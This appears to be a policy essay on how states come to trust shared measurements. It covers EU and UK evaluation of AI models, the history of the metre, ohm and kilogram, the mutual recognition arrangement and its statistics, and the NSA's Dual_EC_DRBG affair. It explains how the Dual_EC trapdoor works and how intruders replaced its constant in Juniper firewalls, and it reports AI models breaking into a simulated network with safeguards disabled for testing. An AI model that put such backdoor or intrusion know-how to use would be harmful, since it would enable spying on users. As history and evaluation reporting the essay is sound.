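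It is hard for a test to be both "standardised" and "state of the art", because European standards usually take years to write and a good test of an AI model may stay useful for only months. The standards are written by CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and companies supply many of the experts on their committees. Once the Commission has approved a standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

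In the meantime, developers can rely on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. The code describes what a rigorous evaluation involves but largely leaves developers to choose the tests, so in practice companies still design most of the measurements the law requires of them. Meta declined to sign the code and has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

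The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

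A withdrawal like Fable's would work differently under these rules, because the Commission would have to act under published powers and the developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But the vague duty also makes the Commission's job harder, since without an agreed protocol it would struggle to prove that a company's tests fell short.

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), Patricia Paskov and three colleagues proposed a dedicated group, within the bodies that the Act created, to develop standards for evaluations. In their view, a good evaluation produces a result that reflects the model rather than a quirk of the setup and that holds outside the laboratory. Other people can also reproduce the evaluation, and other organisations can use it. Outsiders would have trouble reproducing or using PortBench as long as CAISI keeps its tasks private.

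A standing taskforce could update a protocol much faster than a standards committee, and would move some power to design tests from the companies to a public body. It would face the same shortage of independent experts as the proposed American clearinghouse. It could borrow staff from the companies if it disclosed who employs them and kept them out of decisions about their own company's models. It would still have to keep some test questions secret, for the same reason CAISI does.

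### A British test of an American rating

The British government publishes test results but has little power to act on them. UK AISI isn't a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model. On 1 December 2026, it reported that its test results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models' cyber abilities as "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework.

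The evidence came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that both models beat in every run they completed. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never beaten it. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

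How well this supports the rating depends on what "Critical" means, and OpenAI decides that. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model could reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. UK AISI's network was well protected in some respects, but it had no staff trying to throw the intruder out, as a real company would. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models are extremely capable, but somewhat weaker evidence that they meet OpenAI's definition.

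The institute's support is still useful because a company that rates its own product might exaggerate the danger to advertise the model's power, or play it down to avoid stricter safeguards. Readers can now compare OpenAI's claim with the results of a public body that built its own test. But UK AISI needed OpenAI to switch off the models' safeguards, and OpenAI decides what a "Critical" rating obliges it to do. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, before the institute published its findings.

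## How did rival states come to trust each other's measurements?

UK AISI's results are most convincing to governments that already trust Britain. A rival government would want to check the numbers itself, or at least know that Britain couldn't quietly change them. States had the same worry about lengths and weights long before AI, and they have solved much of the problem through metrology, the science of measurement. Chinese and American laboratories now measure the kilogram with separate machines and publish the difference between their results.

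### The bargain of 1875

By the middle of the nineteenth century, many countries used metric standards copied from French ones. The French national archives held the originals, a platinum metre and a platinum kilogram, and the Conservatoire des arts et métiers in Paris linked foreign copies to them. This arrangement suited most users, but not the surveyors measuring distances across Europe's borders, who still used an older French unit, the toise. In 1867 they met in Berlin and called for a new European metre, made under an international commission, and for a European bureau of weights and measures.

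*The origins of the metric system in France and the Metre Convention* (Débarbat and Quinn, 2019) describes how the proposal alarmed French scientists because it didn't place the bureau in France. One scientific body asked the government for a permanent laboratory in Paris under its own direction. The government invited other states to join a commission on a new metre, but it proposed that French scientists should make the metre and didn't mention a bureau. The commission first met on 8 August 1870, about three weeks into France's war with Prussia, and many delegates couldn't come.

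France lost the war, and the new German Empire took Alsace and part of Lorraine. The surveyors had asked for a bureau three years before the fighting started, so the dates don't quite fit the account in Physics World's *The evolution of the metre*, which describes the bureau as originally a means of reconciling the two countries. The war probably did make neutrality more important, though. In 1872 the commission recommended an international, neutral institute in Paris, paid for by all the states that signed a treaty.

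Twenty states sent delegates to Paris in March 1875 to negotiate that treaty. They agreed that somebody had to make and check the new standards, but not on what should happen afterwards. Wilhelm Foerster, the director of the Berlin Observatory, proposed a permanent scientific institute. The rival plan would have turned the institute into a storehouse once the standards were ready. Britain objected that the costs would grow, that a permanent international office would set a bad precedent, and that it had no interest in going metric. The Dutch delegate thought a permanent institute would have too much power, and that its staff would be poor because little interesting work would be left. Arthur Morin, a Frenchman who represented Portugal, ran the Conservatoire and wanted the work for himself.

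France didn't take sides at first. Then its delegate, the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, strongly backed the German plan and won over most of the undecided. Only the Dutch voted for the storehouse, while Britain and Portugal abstained. On 20 May, 17 of the 20 states signed the Metre Convention, which founded the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, its French initials).

Each side got something it cared about. France got the bureau and a new metre as close as possible to its old one, and Germany got an institution that France couldn't control. The treaty's rules, which the US Metric Association has reprinted in English, show how little the signatories wanted to rely on each other's goodwill. A committee of 14 scientists, all from different states, ran the bureau. The committee's chairman, its secretary and the bureau's director also had to come from different countries. A general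 conference, in which every state had one vote, oversaw the committee. The director could enter the vault that held the international metre and kilogram only with the committee's permission and two of its members present. Opening the vault took three keys, and the director, the chairman and the head of the French archives each had one.

The signatories also kept the bureau small. They limited the cost of the building and instruments to 400,000 francs and the annual budget to 100,000. The first budget paid for a director, two deputies, four assistants, a doorkeeper and two office boys. Once the bureau had distributed the standards, the staff would fall to four and the budget to 50,000 francs. States paid in proportion to their population, which counted triple if they required metric measures and double if they only allowed them. Britain still stayed out until 1884.

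With ten employees, the BIPM couldn't force states to do anything. Any state could leave after twelve years if it gave a year's notice, although it would lose its share in the prototypes. The BIPM's influence therefore depended on states finding its work useful enough to keep paying for it.

### Making and sharing the prototypes

French scientists had already started on the new standards. In 1874 they melted about 250 kilograms of platinum and iridium, but iron got into the alloy. Although Britain had refused to sign the treaty, the firm of George Matthey, an English metal refiner, cast most of the replacement in London a few years later.

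To change the kilogram as little as possible, the makers compared three new cylinders with the old French kilogram in 1880, and the committee later chose the closest as the international prototype. The makers polished another forty cylinders to within about a milligram of the right mass. At the first general conference, in 1889, member states drew lots for 34 of them.

Drawing lots meant that no country could pick the best copy, but countries had little need to, because the BIPM had compared the national copies with the prototypes and reported the differences. In *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System*, Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko (2025) regard this as the first formal international comparison of length and mass standards. A kilogram that is 0.3 milligrams too heavy is still usable if its owner knows the error and corrects for it.

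This system was vulnerable because it depended on one object. The prototype was exactly one kilogram by definition, so if it lost a little metal, every other mass would officially become heavier.

### The dispute over the ohm

The metre was an easy case in one respect, because the signatories already agreed on roughly how long it should be. They had no such agreement on the unit of electrical resistance, which is how strongly a material opposes a current, and a lot of money depended on it. Telegraph companies used resistance to find breaks in undersea cables. If a cable had a resistance of 6 British units per mile and a test from the shore gave 600, the company would conclude that the break was 100 miles out. But if the instrument was marked in German units, which were almost 5% smaller, the repair ship would sail nearly five miles too far.

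In 1860 Werner Siemens, the German inventor and industrialist, proposed a unit of electrical resistance, defined as the resistance of a column of mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section at 0°C. Anyone with pure mercury and a good glass tube could reproduce it. His company made telegraph equipment and sold resistance coils marked in his unit.

The British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee on electrical resistance standards in 1861, at the suggestion of the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. The committee wanted a unit that followed from the units of length, mass and time, so that engineers could calculate the energy in a circuit without a conversion factor. Such a unit was elegant but hard to put into practice. James Clerk Maxwell and his colleagues spun a coil of wire in the Earth's magnetic field to determine the unit, and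 the committee then issued standard coils based on the result. British firms made and laid most of the world's undersea cables, so many engineers used the British coils. In the early 1880s, Lord Rayleigh's measurements at Cambridge showed that the coils' resistance was about 1.3% too low.

Each side therefore had a good argument. Siemens's unit was easy to reproduce but arbitrary, while the British unit was soundly defined but had inaccurate coils. In 1881 an international congress of electricians in Paris adopted the British definition and represented it with a mercury column, as the Germans wanted. Wallach and colleagues make the same distinction between definition and instrument for AI tests.

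The delegates still had to decide how long the column should be. Laboratories disagreed, so an international conference settled on a round 106 centimetres in 1884. Better experiments soon showed that this was too short, and a congress in Chicago changed it to 106.3 in 1893. Nobody had to reopen the argument about the definition, because the column's length was only the best current estimate of how to meet it. In 1910 the national laboratories of Britain, Germany, France and the United States compared their resistance and voltage standards directly, which Salzenstein and colleagues count as the first international comparison of its kind.

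The compromise was easier because no company or country stood to lose business. Siemens could sell coils marked in ohms as easily as coils marked in his own unit, and the cable firms had more to gain from a common unit than from a British one.

### Why trade needed another agreement

By the late twentieth century, most large countries had a national metrology institute, a laboratory that keeps the country's official measurement standards. Exporters could still have trouble getting foreign regulators to accept their measurements. *The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015) gives the United States as the main example. Many American regulators required manufacturers to use instruments that the American institute, NIST, had itself calibrated (checked against its own standards). A foreign manufacturer had to pay for this and wait for it, even if its own country's institute was just as good.

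The rule gave the United States some structural power, since companies that wanted to sell there had to meet its requirements. But NIST didn't much like the arrangement, because foreign customers were adding to its workload. From the early 1980s it made agreements with the institutes of the main trading nations and tried to persuade American regulators to accept those institutes' calibrations.

Linking 38 institutes through agreements between pairs of countries would take 703 agreements, and a small country might wait years for a large one to make time for it. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM, noticed the problem in 1983 but was reluctant to intervene in what it saw as a matter between sovereign states. Regional groups of institutes and the organisations that accredit commercial laboratories also wanted a common system. In October 1999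 the directors of 38 national institutes and two international organisations signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA).

### How recognition works

Suppose a national institute wants foreign customers to accept its certificates for one-kilogram weights. It starts by taking part in a key comparison, in which several institutes measure the same thing and publish how far their results agree. A committee of specialists decides which quantities to compare. One institute, the pilot, writes the protocol and organises the work. Often a single object travels from one laboratory to the next, but for the kilogram each institute sends its own weights to the BIPM. The laboratories can use different methods, because the comparison is meant to test whether those methods give the same result.

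Each institute has to report its result, its measurement uncertainty and everything that contributes to that uncertainty. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) says that if a result looks odd, the pilot asks the institute to check its arithmetic but doesn't reveal whether the figure is too high or too low, or by how much, so the institute can't adjust its answer towards everyone else's. The institute also can't withdraw a bad result unless the cause was outside its control, such as damage to the travelling object. All the participants review the first draft of the report, which names every institute, before the specialist committee approves the results for publication.

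One good result doesn't guarantee careful work the rest of the year, so the institute also needs a quality system, which covers things like staff training, records and regular instrument checks. Experts chosen by its regional organisation review this system at least every five years, according to BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023). They may visit the laboratory to observe its work.

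The institute then states which measurements it can offer customers, over what range and with what uncertainty. Experts from its own region examine these claims, and then experts from other regions do. If they approve, the BIPM publishes the claims in an open database, and the other institutes that have joined this part of the arrangement recognise the first institute's certificates for those measurements.

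Recognition can also end. If a comparison contradicts a published claim, the institute's regional organisation has 90 days to present a plan for fixing the problem. The institute can raise its stated uncertainty or withdraw the service. If the plan hasn't resolved the problem within six months of its discovery, the regional organisation must request the claim's removal from public view.

Smaller institutes can join through a regional comparison, without being compared directly with the world's best laboratories. At least one institute in the regional comparison must also have taken part in the global one, so that it can link the two. If a regional laboratory's result is 15 micrograms above the linking institute's, and the linking institute's was 5 below the global reference, the regional laboratory's is about 10 above the reference. This result has the same official standing as one from the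 global comparison, although its uncertainty must also include that of the link.

### The mathematics of agreement

A comparison needs a reference value, and the true value is unknown. One common solution is a weighted mean, which gives more influence to laboratories with smaller uncertainties. If laboratory *i* reports a value *x* with standard uncertainty *u*, which is roughly the typical size of error it expects, then

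$$x_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\sum_i x_i/u_i^2}{\sum_i 1/u_i^2}, \qquad u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/u_i^2}}$$

Because the formula squares the uncertainty, a laboratory that halves its *u* gets four times the weight. The degree of equivalence is the difference between the laboratory's result and the reference, together with the expanded uncertainty *U* of that difference:

$$d_i = x_i - x_{\text{ref}}, \qquad U(d_i) = 2\sqrt{u_i^2 - u_{\text{ref}}^2}$$

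The factor of 2 gives a confidence level of about 95%. The minus sign appears because the laboratory's own result is part of the reference and pulls the reference toward that result. These formulas assume the laboratories' errors are independent. A result agrees with the reference if *d*, ignoring its sign, is no larger than *U*.

In an invented comparison, three laboratories measure how far a weight is from one kilogram. They report +12, +20 and +50 micrograms, with standard uncertainties of 10, 10 and 20. The reference is about 19.8. Laboratory 3 is about 30 above it, but its expanded uncertainty is about 38, so it passes. Now suppose it reports the same +50 but claims an uncertainty of only 10:

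| | Result | *d* and *U* if Laboratory 3 claims 20 | *d* and *U* if it claims 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | +12 | −7.8 (14.9) | −15.3 (16.3) |
| Laboratory 2 | +20 | +0.2 (14.9) | −7.3 (16.3) |
| Laboratory 3 | +50 | +30.2 (37.7) | +22.7 (16.3) |
| Reference | | 19.8 | 27.3 |

Laboratory 3 overclaims its accuracy, which pulls the reference value towards its own result. It still fails the comparison, because the uncertainty it claims is now too small to account for the remaining gap. The shift in the reference value also means that Laboratory 1 only just passes.

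If Laboratory 3 made a bolder claim, an uncertainty of 5, the reference would jump to about 38.7 and all three laboratories would fail. The specialists couldn't tell from the figures alone who was at fault, so they would have to go through each laboratory's list of uncertainties. They could also use the median, which stays at 20 whatever Laboratory 3 claims, but the median ignores real differences in precision between laboratories. The committee normally agrees on the method before the measurements begin, so nobody can choose it after seeing who would benefit.

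A laboratory could also cheat in the other direction, by claiming an uncertainty so large that it would almost certainly pass the comparison. But it would then lose customers, because the uncertainty it offers them must be consistent with its comparison results. Laboratories therefore have a reason to avoid both overstating and understating their precision.

### What states accept and what they keep

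The MRA requires little of governments. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), the text of the MRA, describes it as a technical arrangement between the directors of the institutes, not a diplomatic treaty. The directors sign with their governments' approval but take on no obligations binding in national or international law. They agree to recognise each other's degrees of equivalence and, unless they opt out of this part, each other's certificates. An institute can leave with six months' notice.

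Regulators don't have to accept any of this. An American agency could still insist on a NIST calibration, and each state can still decide what a measurement means for its own laws. For example, two countries could accept the same laboratory's finding that a bottled water contains 8 micrograms of lead per litre but disagree about how much lead is acceptable. If one sets its limit at 10 and the other at 5, the first will allow the water and the second will ban it.

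In practice, regulators and buyers have often accepted foreign certificates. Henson describes a Korean manufacturer building two offshore oil platforms for use in Russia, with about 10,000 measuring instruments that had to be traceable to Russian national standards. Russia's institute relied on the MRA to let the company calibrate them in Korea, which saved $16 million. This happened well before work with Russia was suspended. A similar project for an oil company in the United States saved about $11 million. The figures come from the Korean institute, which has an interest in showing that its work is valuable, but calibrating thousands of instruments at home was plausibly much cheaper.

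Countries don't have equal influence under the arrangement. Of the nearly 24,000 measurement capabilities in the database in 2015, about 45% belonged to Europe's regional organisation and under 2% to Africa's. Global key comparisons are normally open only to members of the relevant specialist committee, which are supposed to be the most competent laboratories in the field. These laboratories also help decide what to compare, which gives them considerable power over the system, though Henson reports that they mostly complained about the amount of work. By 2015 the database listed 898 key comparisons, and a limited number of leading institutes did a disproportionate share of running them and reviewing other institutes' claims.

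### The kilogram after 2019

On 20 May 2019 the kilogram stopped depending on the cylinder in the BIPM's vault. Scientists now define it by giving an exact value to the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics. Any country with the right equipment can make its own kilogram from this definition without asking the BIPM for a copy.

Most of the institutes that do this use a Kibble balance. It supports the weight of an object with the magnetic force on a coil that carries a current *I*. The operators then move the same coil through the same magnetic field at speed *v* and measure the voltage *V* that this produces. Combining the two steps cancels out the strength of the magnet and the length of the wire, which are hard to measure well:

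$$m = \frac{VI}{gv}$$

Here *g* is the strength of gravity at the balance. Quantum effects link the electrical measurements to the Planck constant. Other institutes use a nearly perfect silicon sphere. They measure its volume and the spacing of its atoms, calculate how many atoms it contains, and correct for the thin layers on its surface.

The independent experiments didn't agree well enough. In 2017 the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM) reviewed eight measurements of the Planck constant. Some differed by as much as four standard uncertainties, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If every institute had used its own kilogram, national standards would have been less consistent under the new definition than under the old one.

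The CCM therefore asked institutes to take part in regular comparisons and, for the time being, to use a consensus value instead of passing on their own results. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest comparison, which had ten participants. To enter, an institute needed a standard uncertainty below 200 micrograms and a peer-reviewed paper about its experiment.

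Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, give the results of all three comparisons since the change. These are some of them, in micrograms above or below the mass unit that the BIPM maintains from the old prototype, with standard uncertainties in brackets:

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −3.4 (11.8) | +3.8 (11.2) | +9.5 (11.8) |
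| Germany | −39.9 (12.8) | −46.3 (14.2) | −18.5 (13.7) |
| United States | −18.5 (27.0) | −15.8 (26.6) | −15.0 (13.5) |
| Japan | −16.6 (21.4) | −8.6 (23.4) | −21.5 (21.0) |
| China | −30.5 (45.6) | +2.0 (40.6) | −32.2 (29.3) |
| Reference from all eligible results | −18.8 (7.5) | −15.2 (7.4) | −10.7 (6.4) |

The American and Chinese results are consistent in every round. The disagreement is between Canada and Germany, allies that claimed the smallest uncertainties in the first two rounds. By the formulas above, both fell outside their expanded uncertainties in 2021. Canada was 19 micrograms above the reference, with an allowance of about 17, and Germany was 31 below it, with an allowance of about 24. Their results carried most of the weight in the average, so the reference lay between two precise results that didn't agree with each other. In 2024 the German result was well within its allowance,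 while Canada's was still at the edge.

Taiwan's institute also took part in 2024, under the name Chinese Taipei, but its result didn't count towards the reference because Taiwan isn't a member state of the Metre Convention. Including its result would have moved the reference by only about 0.4 micrograms. The institute also relied on German measurements for several properties of its silicon sphere, so its result wasn't fully independent.

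Since 1 March 2026, the consensus value for the kilogram has been 1 kilogram minus 12 micrograms, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) explains that this is the mass the old prototype now has. To match it, an institute has to lower the value of its national kilogram by 5 micrograms compared with the previous consensus value, from 2023. NIST tells American mass laboratories to mention the new value in their statements of traceability. The 12-microgram difference doesn't matter to nearly everyone else, since it amounts to 12 milligrams on a tonne of gold.

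The figure of −12 micrograms is partly a matter of policy. The CCM averages the references from the last three comparisons, which gives −14.9, about 8 micrograms below the 2023 value of −7. A rule the committee had already adopted lets it limit each change to 5 micrograms, so that the world's mass scale doesn't jump whenever somebody improves an experiment or a new institute joins. A task group reviewed the result and applied the limit. The committee also chose the uncertainty of 20 micrograms. Statistics alone would have given 4.7, but the committee preferred a figure typical of a mature experiment.

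Decisions like these could let a few people favour their own laboratories, but the task group had little room to do so. The rule already existed, the individual results are public, and the limit moved the value by only 3 micrograms, which happened to bring it closer to the latest comparison. The group's eight members came from the BIPM and from institutes in Britain, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Japan and the United States. None came from China, although it had taken part in all three comparisons.

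The best-equipped institutes give up the most under this arrangement. Canada and Germany each spent years building an experiment that could produce a kilogram independently, then agreed to use a value that neither had measured. A country with no such experiment gets the same kilogram. The consensus value still depends on the old system in one way, because the CCM expresses it as a difference from the unit that the BIPM maintains with 12 platinum-iridium standards. The BIPM uses three of these only once every five years, to check whether wear has changed the others.

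The CCM intends the consensus value to be temporary. Once the independent results agree within their stated uncertainties, institutes will be able to pass on their own kilograms. The gap between Canada's and Germany's results shrank from 50 micrograms in 2021 to 28 in 2024, but the committee hasn't yet decided that the results are close enough.

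## Where did trust in shared measurement break down?

Canada's and Germany's kilogram standards disagreed in 2021, but the two countries kept comparing them. In 2022, most of Europe stopped comparing standards with Russia for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of Russian measurements.

NIST, which keeps America's measurement standards and houses CAISI, also publishes standards for cryptography, which keeps messages and payments private. It too lost trust in 2013, when leaked documents suggested that one of its cryptography standards contained a secret way in for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications.

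### Europe breaks off comparisons

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three weeks later, the joint committee that links the BIPM with the world's six regional metrology organisations met online. Two of the six, EURAMET and COOMET, had members on opposite sides of the war or close to it. EURAMET covers most of Europe, and COOMET, the Euro-Asian organisation, included Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

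According to BIPM's *Report of the 45th Meeting of the JCRB* (2022), chairman Martin Milton spoke in his opening remarks of "events outside of our control" and reminded everyone of the committee's terms of reference. He later thanked Ukraine's institute for that year's World Metrology Day poster. Pavel Neyezhmakov, a Ukrainian member of COOMET's delegation, did not attend.

Jörn Stenger, who represented EURAMET, was more direct. He read out a recommendation from its board that members end or suspend every project involving public institutions from Russia or Belarus, or finish the work without them. The recommendation followed from the European Union's sanctions policy. The next day he explained that it covered both joint comparisons and EURAMET's review of what Russian and Belarusian institutes claim they can measure.

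EURAMET later sent the BIPM a list of the eight comparisons affected. Three were regional key comparisons, two in the measurement of light and one in length, and five were supplementary comparisons, which meet needs that key comparisons don't cover. Institutes around the world register about 35 new key comparisons a year, so the immediate disruption was small.

Refusing to review a claim is also a weak sanction, because other regions can still review it. If none offers to within three weeks, the claim goes forward for publication without outside review. The committee learned in March 2023 that this had happened to a few claims in the previous year, though nobody connected them with Russia. Europe also has many of the people best able to spot an exaggerated claim, so by withdrawing them EURAMET could make it slightly easier for a Russian laboratory to exaggerate without being caught.

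EURAMET aimed the suspension at two governments and tried to spare everyone else. In *Solidarity with Ukraine*, it offered to keep working with COOMET's other members and to support those that the war had affected.

In October 2022 Ukraine's economy ministry told COOMET that Ukraine was suspending its part in the organisation's bodies and wanted to join EURAMET (COOMET, 2022). By March 2023 both Ukraine and Georgia took part in the recognition arrangement through EURAMET instead of COOMET, and COOMET's list of published capabilities had shrunk by 379, according to BIPM's *Report of the 46th Meeting of the JCRB* (2023). The two countries' laboratories could presumably measure the same things as before, but EURAMET still had to satisfy itself about their quality systems.

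Europe and Asia didn't split neatly into two blocs. Slovakia, an EU member, attended a COOMET committee meeting in October 2022 with Russia, Belarus, China and seven other countries. Kazakhstan also attended, and by March 2023 its institute was a partner organisation of EURAMET.

### What Russia kept and what it lost

Russia was one of the first signatories of the Metre Convention in 1875 and is still a member. As of February 2026, BIPM's *Member State* pages also list it in the recognition arrangement and on specialist committees, including those for length, mass and temperature. Employees of Russian institutes took part in BIPM training in 2025. All six regional organisations, including COOMET, sent voting delegations to the joint committee in 2022 and 2023. Between those meetings, the number of institutes in the arrangement fell from 252 to 251.

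Cuba and Sudan lost their status as associates of the BIPM's general conference in January 2022 because they hadn't paid their subscriptions for three years. Russia invaded Ukraine, another member state, the next month and kept its membership.

Russia did lose its place on the CIPM, the 18-member committee that supervises the BIPM. In June 2022 the committee included Neyezhmakov and a Russian, Fedor Bulygin, who had joined in 2014. That November, according to BIPM's *Results of the election of the CIPM* (2022), the member states re-elected Neyezhmakov and twelve others and chose five new members. None of the 18 was Russian. Bulygin attended one last meeting online the following March, and BIPM's *Session I of the 112th meeting of the CIPM* lists him among the outgoing members.

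The timing suggests a punishment, but the BIPM gave no reason for the result, and it is unclear whether Bulygin stood for re-election. Mexico and Singapore, neither of which was at war, also had members on the old committee and none on the new one. The committee has 18 seats for 64 member states, so most countries have no member on it.

Ukraine no longer has a seat either. Neyezhmakov had already left the committee when the BIPM invited nominations in early 2026. The BIPM's *Elections during the CGPM meeting* (2026) names the 18 people elected on 15 October, who include an American and a Chinese member but nobody from Russia or Ukraine. Only accredited delegates can read the documents about the candidates, so outsiders can't tell whether either country nominated anyone.

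A long suspension could do more harm than the first list of eight comparisons suggests. A comparison shows how well a laboratory measured on one occasion, and it becomes weaker evidence as equipment and staff change. Russian institutes can look for partners elsewhere, but a European buyer would find it increasingly hard to get recent evidence linking a Russian certificate to a laboratory in the buyer's own country, even if both sides were still measuring accurately.

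### The random number generator

Even an excellent cipher is useless if an eavesdropper can predict the random numbers that a computer uses to make its encryption keys. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved ways of generating these numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was far slower than the other three, and researchers had found that its output wasn't quite random.

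The generator uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of *sQ* and uses *sP* to make its next secret number. Somebody who sees *sQ* shouldn't be able to find *sP*.

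But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

$$d\,(sQ) = s\,(dQ) = sP$$

If *d* is 5 and *s* is 7, the eavesdropper sees 7*Q*, multiplies it by 5 and gets 35*Q*, which is the same point as 7*P*. That reveals the next secret number, which the eavesdropper can use to predict everything the generator produces afterwards. The generator omits 16 bits from each output, but this leaves at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try very quickly.

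The standard didn't explain how the NSA had chosen *Q*, so users couldn't rule out that somebody knew *d*. People involved in the drafting had noticed the problem. In 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked a colleague on the project where *Q* came from. The colleague replied that the NSA had vetoed generating it openly and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly. In January 2005 two cryptographers at Certicom, a Canadian company, described the trapdoor in a patent application. NIST responded by adding instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points, but hardly anyone did.

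Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible trapdoor at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They didn't accuse the NSA of building one. The warning got plenty of attention from specialists, but NIST left the generator in its standard.

In September 2013, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The documents showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme whose aims included influencing commercial encryption standards. The New York Times linked the programme to the 2006 standard. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for public comment. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly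 weakened the product.

Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states as fact that the NSA inserted a backdoor. Most cryptographers would probably agree, though the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody has published *d* for the official points, and the NSA hasn't admitted to knowing it. Michael Wertheimer, then the agency's research director, wrote in 2015 that it was regrettable that the NSA had not dropped support for the generator after the 2007 warning.

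Only someone who knows *d* should be able to use a backdoor like this, but an intruder can replace *Q*. Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own *Q*. In 2012 intruders changed the *Q* in Juniper's code, which would have let them read protected traffic if they knew the matching *d*. Juniper found the change only in 2015. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had linked the intrusion to Chinese hackers. If so, a design that the NSA had promoted helped a rival state spy on users of American equipment.

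### How NIST tried to repair the damage

NIST asked seven outside experts to examine what had gone wrong. They included Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. In July 2014 their reports criticised NIST for depending too much on the NSA. The experts wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers, keep better records of its decisions and reject the NSA's advice when it had reason to.

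NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the draft of its revised standard in April 2014 and published the final version without the generator in June 2015. In 2016 it adopted new procedures, including a commitment to acknowledge contributions from NSA staff. But US law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, which has expertise that NIST needs. The NSA also both protects the American government's communications and intercepts other people's, and these two jobs can conflict.

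NIST had already used a better method to choose AES, now the most widely used cipher in the world. It held an open contest in which rival teams published their designs and spent years trying to break each other's. A design by two Belgians won in 2000. In 2016 NIST started a similar contest for encryption that could resist quantum computers, and it published the first resulting standards in 2024.

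Even that didn't satisfy everyone. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered his own designs in the contest, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA over it. He had a personal interest in the result, but he would have had little reason to sue if the process had been fully open.

### American ciphers at the ISO

The Dual_EC_DRBG affair also made it harder for the United States to get other American designs accepted. In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices such as sensors, and American delegates proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In September 2017 Reuters reported that experts from several countries were holding up the proposal because they feared the NSA knew how to break the ciphers. They included experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all close partners of the United States. The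 NSA dropped the weaker versions, but ISO's cryptography experts rejected the stronger ones in April 2018.

Nobody had published a practical attack on the complete ciphers, and they were simple enough that a trapdoor would have been hard to hide. The NSA's supporters could reasonably complain that ISO was judging the designer rather than the ciphers. Sceptics answered that the NSA had explained too little about its design choices, and that given its record they had no reason to assume good faith. ISO already had other ciphers for small devices, so its members lost little by turning these down. Another ISO committee accepted both families for radio-frequency tags later in 2018.

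### The mystery of the seeds

NIST had published another set of numbers from the NSA in 2000, and people were still arguing about them in 2026. They belonged to five elliptic curves that NIST recommended for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Each curve has the form

$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b \pmod p$$

where *p* is a large prime number and *b* is a constant. As far as anyone knows, nearly every *b* is safe, but an unusual one might make the curve easier to break. To show that they hadn't simply picked a convenient *b*, the designers took a number called a seed, scrambled it with a standard function and derived *b* from the result. Anyone could repeat that calculation. But a designer who knew of a secret weakness could have tried seed after seed until one led to a weak curve, and the NSA didn't explain where its seeds had come from.

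The suspicion went back to the 1970s, when the NSA helped with a cipher called DES. It contained unexplained tables of numbers, which many people thought might hide a trapdoor. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained that the tables protected it against a form of attack that outsiders hadn't discovered when it was designed. But the critics were partly right, because the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break.

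*A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) recounts that when NIST proposed an NSA-designed signature method in the early 1990s, supporters of the competing RSA method claimed that the NSA's method had a backdoor. RSA was patented and expensive to license, so its supporters had a commercial reason to make this claim.

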